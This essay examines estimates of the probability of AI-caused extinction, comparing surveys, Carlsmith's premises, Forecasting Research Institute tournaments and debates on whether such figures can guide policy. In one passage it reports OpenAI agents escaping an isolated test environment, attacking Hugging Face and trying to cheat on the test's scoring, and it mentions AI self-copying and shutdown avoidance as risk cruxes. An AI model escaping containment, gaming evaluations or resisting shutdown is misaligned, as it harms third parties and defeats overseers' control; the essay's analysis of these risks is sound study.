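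In a more recent experiment, researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's question. The median answer was again 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). This agreement adds little evidence for the estimate, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included reports of the survey itself.

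A survey can also ask about the danger without asking for a probability. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent called it very plausible and 33 percent somewhat plausible. A respondent could choose "very plausible" while believing the chance is 5 percent or 60 percent. Reporting that most researchers think AI is likely to endanger humanity within five years would therefore mistake a judgment of possibility for one of probability.

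### Overall judgment

Many people weigh everything they know and name a figure. Toby Ord's one in ten, in *The Precipice*, is mostly of this kind, although it has a simple structure. He took the general view among AI experts to be that there was about an even chance of AI surpassing people at almost every task within a century. His total therefore implies that, if such AI arrives, the chance of an existential catastrophe is

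0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 20 percent.

He justified that judgment by citing the difficulty of aligning such systems, but did not calculate it. He also warned that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Carlsmith's figures imply a chance of only about 8 percent once APS systems become possible (5.1 ÷ 65). The two men defined the technology and the catastrophe differently, so the gap may not be entirely a disagreement about AI.

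Other researchers have given higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no government regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high.

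Irving and Nanda were speaking in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. Carlsmith sees a similar problem in his own case, since most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

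An exact figure can still rest on a rough judgment. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why* gives a 30 percent chance that recent interest from AI companies and governments will be enough to fix the problem of systems escaping control. If that figure could as easily have been 25 or 35, the decimals in 17.42 are meaningless. In an interview quoted in *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), Hinton calls 10 percent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

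In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes starting to form such a judgment. He had always worried more about climate change. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and announced he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

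Gowers thinks of the debate as having layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of when they first hear about the danger, the next contains the standard replies, and above those are replies to the replies. In January 2025 he was still arguing that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks most of his arguments then were of a kind that well-informed people had answered long ago. If he is right about the layers, a person's p(doom) may depend on how far they have read, and people who are already worried have more reason to keep reading.

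Gowers does not argue for a specific probability of extinction, and says he is "far too uncertain" to press any particular position. He mentions a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years, but only as a view that some circles would not find extreme. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 times a population of just over eight billion gives that result. The result is the same whether the initial risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, so the calculation can't be used to estimate the risk.

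### Which inputs are evidence?

Researchers can already study some of Carlsmith's premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his argument to several claims, including that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, develop goals that conflict with human goals, and seek power to achieve them. Experiments and accidents involving existing models bear on all of these claims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. The attack is evidence that capable systems can pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner notes.

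Evidence of this kind can raise the estimate only so far. Suppose that recent progress convinced us that the first two premises were certain, so that people will be able to build APS systems and will have strong reasons to do so. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the result would be

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9 percent.

A much higher or lower estimate would require different views about how hard alignment is, how people would respond to warnings, and whether a damaging failure would grow into a complete loss of control. Tests on current models can provide evidence about the first. For the other two, we have only analogies, such as nuclear power, and a general sense of how institutions behave. The sixth premise is partly a moral judgment about how bad it would be for people to lose power, which no experiment on an AI system could settle. Survey answers and overall judgments combine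 all of these, so a reader can't separate the evidence in them from the analogies, general impressions and moral judgments.

None of these methods requires anyone to infer that a catastrophe is likely because it is possible. Carlsmith says his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he counts that against it. But someone can still make that inference within a calculation by writing down 50 percent for a step when they have no idea how likely it is. Doing this for all six of Carlsmith's premises would give 1.6 percent. It would give 6.25 percent with the four survival stories and 12.5 percent with Carlsmith's three-premise version, though the person would have learned nothing about AI. Carlsmith gives reasons for most of his figures, which readers can dispute one by one. His 40 percent for the third premise, which he says he finds much harder to think about, comes closest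 to a placeholder for "I don't know", and doubling it would double his answer.

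## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded, brought AI experts and superforecasters together in 2022 and again in 2023 to debate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The experts thought extinction several times more likely than the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

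### The 2022 tournament

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They then read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, FRI designed the tournament to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accurate predictions.

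Because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, as it could for 2024, it rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers to the distant questions. This gave everyone a reason to study the other side's views, although someone could earn the reward while being completely wrong about AI.

The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if at least 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median answers, published in July 2023, were:

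| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the implied share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is about 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of the individual ratios. But they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether anyone would survive one.

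According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce shared estimates. The two groups did not reach shared estimates, but they had 172 questions to answer on many subjects, so some participants may not have thought about AI for very long.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

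In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a single topic, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree and want to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which summarises a March 2024 report, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts whom FRI found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

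Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments in the project.

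Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement. However, one reader of the results noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the concerned group's arguments.

FRI asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

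The concerned group's other strong cruxes tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often discussed, did not seem to be a strong crux. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds.

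Part of the reason for such small effects is mathematical. Suppose that a concerned forecaster at 20 percent would fall to 10 percent if testers found nothing dangerous by 2030, and considers that result as likely as not. To be consistent, the forecaster must be ready to rise to 30 percent if testers do find something, because

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20.

A consistent forecaster can't expect to become less worried. Learning the answer to a question will therefore narrow the gap on average only if the two sides expect different answers, so that the result surprises at least one of them. FRI makes the related point that people who could settle much of their disagreement with one question would probably disagree less already.

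The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent. The sceptics also gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, while the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

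The concerned group and the sceptics differed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. FRI attributes the rest of the disagreement to different views on how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

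### Did the concerned experts have a probability in mind?

Someone who believes only that AI could kill everyone has no reason to put the probability at 20 percent rather than 2 percent. If the experts were concerned only because extinction is possible, we would expect them to refuse to give a number, or to abandon their number once a well-prepared opponent asked how they got it.

They did neither. The first part of this test is weak because anyone who joins a forecasting project has already agreed to give numbers. The second part is more informative. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen by a fifth but was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

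The concerned group could say what would change their estimate, which matters more than how firmly they held it, because people can be stubborn about a guess. If testers found no dangerous abilities by 2030, the group would worry less, because AI would have improved for years without developing them. They also distinguished between outcomes and between time periods, as people do when they have a probability in mind. This doesn't show that the probability is accurate, and these eleven people may have reasoned more carefully than others who warn about AI.

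If answering one of the best questions the two groups could find would close only a twentieth of the gap between them, most of their disagreement rests on beliefs that events before 2030 are unlikely to change. This is a problem for both groups, because it makes a forecast of 0.12 percent as hard to test as a forecast of 20 percent.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", contrasting the superforecasters' 0.38 percent with 30.5 percent from nine other forecasters. Comparing those figures exaggerates the disagreement, because the higher one is the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while the lower one is the chance that it kills everyone by 2100. FRI's participants disagreed widely even when they answered the same question, so at least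 one group must be badly wrong. But Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which implies that she has some grounds for preferring one forecast to another.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

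| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where they turned out to be right. Across all 38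 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, which describes a 2025 FRI study, reports that experts and superforecasters did not expect certain dangerous biological abilities before 2030, although AI models already had some of them. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly too much.

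### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

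In September, the Forecasting Research Institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading AI models search the web and estimate the chance of various disasters. AIRO publishes their median estimates. The table combines the experts' medians with the first AIRO forecasts, dated 10 September, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
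|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These forecasters give higher estimates for later deadlines, so by "10 percent" they mean more than that they can't rule a disaster out. The experts also think a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

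The superforecasters on the panel gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 percent from the experts and 35 percent from the public. Superforecasters can therefore be more worried than experts about AI accidents of a size that has occurred many times before.

The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The sceptics of 2023 said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so it would be useful to ask them the same questions again.

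The AI models' forecasts are harder to interpret. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Harford, who calls the project the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, reports less than 5 percent by 2050 rather than 6, but FRI runs the models every week, so the number may have fallen by the time he wrote. He sees an advantage in also asking about smaller losses, because we can observe them and they might tell us something about larger ones.

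FRI trusts the models partly because one of them matched superforecasters on FRI's own forecasting test in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that the test uses ordinary questions and that researchers don't yet know how much accuracy declines on other kinds. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI models did significantly worse when a question began with an "if". That is a reason to be cautious about another AIRO result, that the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high if AI improves faster than the models forecast.

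None of the figures in the table is a probability of extinction. FRI's announcement of AIRO reports Amodei's 25 percent as a chance of human extinction, but he gave that figure for a wider range of bad outcomes.

### Precedents, experts and definitions

FRI suggests that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Both groups argued from precedent but disagreed about which past events were similar, so it is a little misleading to say that one side used base rates (the frequencies of similar past events) and the other used theory.

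The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's results suggested that they had to, because they were predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument's failure to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is bad.

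The second reader is right that a long argument isn't more reliable just because a conclusion needs one. The superforecasters' record on AI weakens the rest of the reply, because their caution led them to make wrong forecasts on this subject. But forecasters only had to extend a trend to predict that test scores would keep rising, so the experts' greater success at that does little to support a long argument about how AI would kill everyone.

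The choice of experts probably also explains much of the disagreement. FRI chose the concerned group for their concern about AI, so we can't infer the typical AI researcher's view from their 20 percent estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but in 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel gave 5 percent for a very similar event. AI had improved faster than expected in the meantime, which should have made people more worried, so the estimate most likely fell because FRI asked different experts. The panel's 5 percent is only 2.3 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 2.13 percent.

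Different definitions of "catastrophe" explain much of the variation between studies. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by then at 0.3 percent. The MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, while LEAP set the threshold at more than 800 million deaths.

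Different definitions can't explain why participants in a single study disagree so much, since they all answered the same question. But definitions may still affect how we describe the disagreement. For example, FRI's 2023 definition, unlike Carlsmith's, does not cover a permanent loss of control to AI in which civilisation survives.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Both groups may also be bad at estimating rare events. Forecasters get little practice at telling 1 percent from 0.1 percent, and tournaments hardly reward them for it. Under the Brier score, a common rule that penalises a forecast by the square of its error, someone who gives 0.1 percent to an event with a true chance of 1 percent can expect an extra penalty of

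(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

Someone who gives 50 percent to an event with a true chance of 60 percent can expect an extra penalty of 0.01, more than a hundred times as large. A person could therefore become a superforecaster without being any good at estimating very small probabilities.

The mistake would also take a long time to notice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events that really have a 1 percent chance. There is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens and the forecaster looks faultless. It would take about 300 such events to bring that chance down to about 5 percent, and nobody has a record of 300 resolved questions about events as strange as AI extinction.

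A survey's answer format can add to the error. If it accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes the sceptics' 0.12 percent has to enter either 0, which implies certainty, or 1, which is about eight times too high. A "one in X" format lets the same person write 1 in 800, but it also makes 1 in 80,000 easy to write, and few people could say which they meant. Rounding could have inflated some of the higher medians, and a habit of choosing an impressively large X could have lowered some of the lower ones. FRI has said it is working on methods to improve low-probability forecasts.

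A percentage from a forecasting survey is not always the probability of an outcome. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error that the institute has since corrected. One question asked panelists to predict other panelists' views, but the original report presented their answers as probabilities of the outcome. A panelist who expects 20 percent of the panel to say that AI progress was rapid may still be almost certain that it won't be rapid.

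### From short questions to a century

We can estimate how far the 2025 results should change our view of extinction. Suppose we began by giving equal weight to the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which averages about 1.7 percent. The experts had on average given 2.5 times as much probability to the AI outcomes that occurred (24.6 ÷ 9.7). If we treat the four outcomes as one surprise, because they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, the experts' view now deserves about 72 percent of the weight:

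0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 0.38 ≈ 2.3 percent.

Treating the outcomes as separate surprises would favour the experts more strongly, but the result could never exceed their own 3 percent.

Even this modest increase rests on the assumption that people who are right about AI progress are also more likely to be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned experts already agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, so learning that it may come sooner doesn't settle their main disagreement.

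Short-term questions may also reward the wrong habits for forecasting extinction. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If some kind of upheaval strikes once a century on average, a person who always predicts that next year will be like this one will be right 99 times out of 100, but that record is almost no help in judging whether the upheaval will come by 2100.

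Big Think reports an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years before anyone can begin to tell whether short-run accuracy goes with long-run accuracy. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups expected that outcome.

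## Can such probabilities guide policy?

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, 2024), they accept that forecasters may make such estimates and that companies may find them useful. But they hold governments to a higher standard, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If two strangers announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to ask for the evidence behind p(doom) estimates.

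A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the number from a theory that has worked elsewhere, or by showing a good record of earlier forecasts. Critics argue that nobody can do any of these for human extinction caused by AI.

### Past events, theories and track records

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which seemed unique in 2015, could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency changes. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that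 killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They concede that AI differs from the other cases only in degree, since no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. This suggests that the analogies are very weak evidence rather than worthless.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help researchers calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

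That leaves the forecaster's track record, which is hard to check for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks.

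That conclusion is too strong, because we could check the cautious forecaster's 1 percent forecasts separately. Among 2,000 events given 1 percent whose true chances were between 0 and 1 percent, about 10 would happen, while the forecasts imply 20. The mistake would then be fairly obvious. But collecting 2,000 such events would require about 200,000 forecasts, and those forecasts would still not be about AI extinction.

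Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. Harford explains that Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, the result favours the second forecast by only 1.11 to one (0.999 ÷ 0.9), and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare them.

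Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become like religious arguments. Her objection works better against warnings without a deadline than against forecasts with one. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 50 percent and another thinks it nearly impossible, our survival would favour the second view by about two to one. But a government that has to decide now can't use a result from 2036.

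### False precision

Many critics object less to the guess than to expressing it as a number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that when a well-known expert gives one, we are being asked to trust the expert rather than a method. Bareis and colleagues complain that calculations make speculation look objective. They treat "predictive precision" as an impression that writers create partly through rhetoric, much as they create a sense of threat.

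Hinton estimates 10 to 20 percent, but he calls all such figures wild guesses. That disclaimer is easy to lose. For example, Shendruk's table of p(doom) estimates lists each person's name, job and number, but not how sure the person is.

People may also misunderstand what someone means by a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Experts were bewildered, since a 15 percent chance of extinction would be an appalling risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think we might as well leave the numbers out, because experts use them to express vague fears and policymakers then convert them back.

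Leaving out the probabilities would not make the message clearer, however. When people hear that something is "possible", they may think of a 40 percent chance or of a tiny one. Khan's figure of 15 percent at least showed that she and the experts disagreed about what counts as a small risk, which nobody would have noticed if she had said only that she was optimistic.

A better remedy is to ask how someone arrived at the number. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster, recommends studying the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". Carlsmith's six premises make this possible, but Hubinger's post does not. A government could reasonably give some weight to Carlsmith's estimate and almost none to Hubinger's, even though Hubinger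 may know more about current AI systems.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares AI researchers who exchange extinction estimates with founders who promise investors absurd profits. Investors can tolerate such promises because they back many start-ups and need only one to succeed. A government can't rely on its good guesses to make up for its bad ones in this way, because it has only one civilisation to protect.

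### Why critics ask for numbers and then reject them

Mueller and Stewart criticised homeland security officials for using adjectives instead of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who warn about AI for using numbers. They call the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which has no numbers, "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it. Someone who warns of extinction could fairly complain that no warning would satisfy both pairs of critics.

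Both criticisms can be right, because a policy argument needs a likelihood and the likelihood needs support. An official who gives no likelihood hasn't shown that the policy is worth its cost, and neither has a forecaster who gives one but can't explain it. Mueller and Stewart didn't want officials to make up numbers, and their break-even calculation did not require an estimate of how likely an attack was. They could also compare the result with decades of attacks, but no such record exists for AI extinction.

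The two pairs of critics do disagree about the numberless statement. It says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which would require money and attention, and Mueller and Stewart would want to know how likely the danger is before agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the statement avoids false precision, but it leaves readers to guess the probability. An unsupported number is usually easier to correct than a missing one, because critics can see what they are disputing.

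### Can a government avoid using a probability?

A government that refuses to estimate the chance of a disaster still has to decide what to do about it, and its decision can imply an estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster that costs $200 billion. If ministers compare costs with expected losses and turn the safeguard down, they are acting as though the yearly chance of the disaster is below 0.5 percent. This gives only an upper limit, and it doesn't apply if they refused for another reason, such as a belief that the safeguard is unjust.

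Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on judgments of probability. They say Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for that label at roughly 0.015 percent. They also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a comparison of two probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities but aim to describe the "median outcome". A median is the midpoint of a probability distribution, so describing it still requires a view about which futures are more likely.

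Defenders of subjective probabilities add that we can check them for consistency. Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 2 percent chance if governments regulate AI strictly and a 10 percent chance if they don't, and considers strict regulation as likely as not. Their overall probability has to be

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 percent.

If a forecaster has been telling reporters that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, but their estimates with and without regulation imply a different figure, at least one of the numbers is wrong. We can use this check to catch careless forecasters, but not to decide which consistent forecaster to believe. Someone who gives 20 percent with regulation, 100 percent without it and 60 percent overall also passes, provided they think regulation is 50 percent likely.

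Ignorance about the danger is evidence of neither safety nor danger. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander named the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that things will be fine because nobody can predict what AI will do. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, called a similar habit "null hypothesis football", in which people assume the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, when they could as easily assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. But if we really knew nothing, we would have no more reason to stop AI than to hurry it along, as Schneier's objection to worst-case thinking implies.

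Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander replied in the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that because the risk is uncertain, a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. This is a strong objection, because a government that tests its policies only against the lowest plausible risk will behave much as if it knew the risk was low.

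Some people hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would probably say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. But when a state lets companies build a technology that might kill everyone, it exposes the public to that danger because it believes the danger is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. The principle is more persuasive for harms that fall on people who have chosen to accept them.

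### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians think a person with poor evidence should have a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single one. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. Someone who gives the event exactly 10 percent would buy the ticket for anything below $10 and sell it for anything above. Someone whose range is 1 to 20 percent would buy it for up to $1 and sell it for $20 or more, but would do neither at prices in between.

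For a decision, what matters is whether every number in the range leads to the same choice. Suppose the chance of a disaster is somewhere between 1 and 20 percent, and a safeguard would remove the danger completely:

| Cost of the safeguard, as a share of the loss | Worth buying at 1%? | Worth buying at 20%? | Does the range settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | yes | yes | yes, buy it |
| 5% | no | yes | no |
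| 30% | no | no | yes, don't buy it |

For the safeguard that costs 5 percent of the loss, the decision-maker needs either better evidence or another rule, such as using the highest probability in the range or leaving things as they are. Choosing that rule is partly a judgment about how much caution the stakes warrant, which more forecasting won't settle.

The ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single number, since few people could say why theirs starts at 1 percent and not 0.5. A very wide range can also make learning impossible. Suppose we get evidence that is 2.5 times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. The range of 1 to 20 percent rises to about 2.5 to 38 percent, but a range of 0 to 100 percent stays the same no matter how much of this evidence we get.

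People who have some idea which parts of the range are more likely can average over it, but the average may mislead readers. Suppose a minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the average is 3.7 percent, almost all of it from the highest value. Bates, in the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up by rewarding people for reporting the average of their range, when the median may be closer to what they believe.

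The minister who has to act today should still use 3.7 percent. If there were three unrelated dangers, one at each level, and the minister couldn't tell them apart, their average chance of causing disaster would be 3.7 percent. The median becomes more useful if the minister has time to investigate first. In two cases out of three, the minister would learn that the risk is 1 percent or less, and might avoid an expensive precaution.

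### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A forecaster may calculate a probability correctly from an argument that turns out to be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this. They were interested in reassurances about very unlikely disasters, such as physicists' arguments that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

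P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability that the argument gives, and P(X|not A) is the probability we would assign if we learned that the argument was unsound. We weight the first by the probability that the argument is sound and the second by the probability that it is unsound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't mean that disaster is coming.

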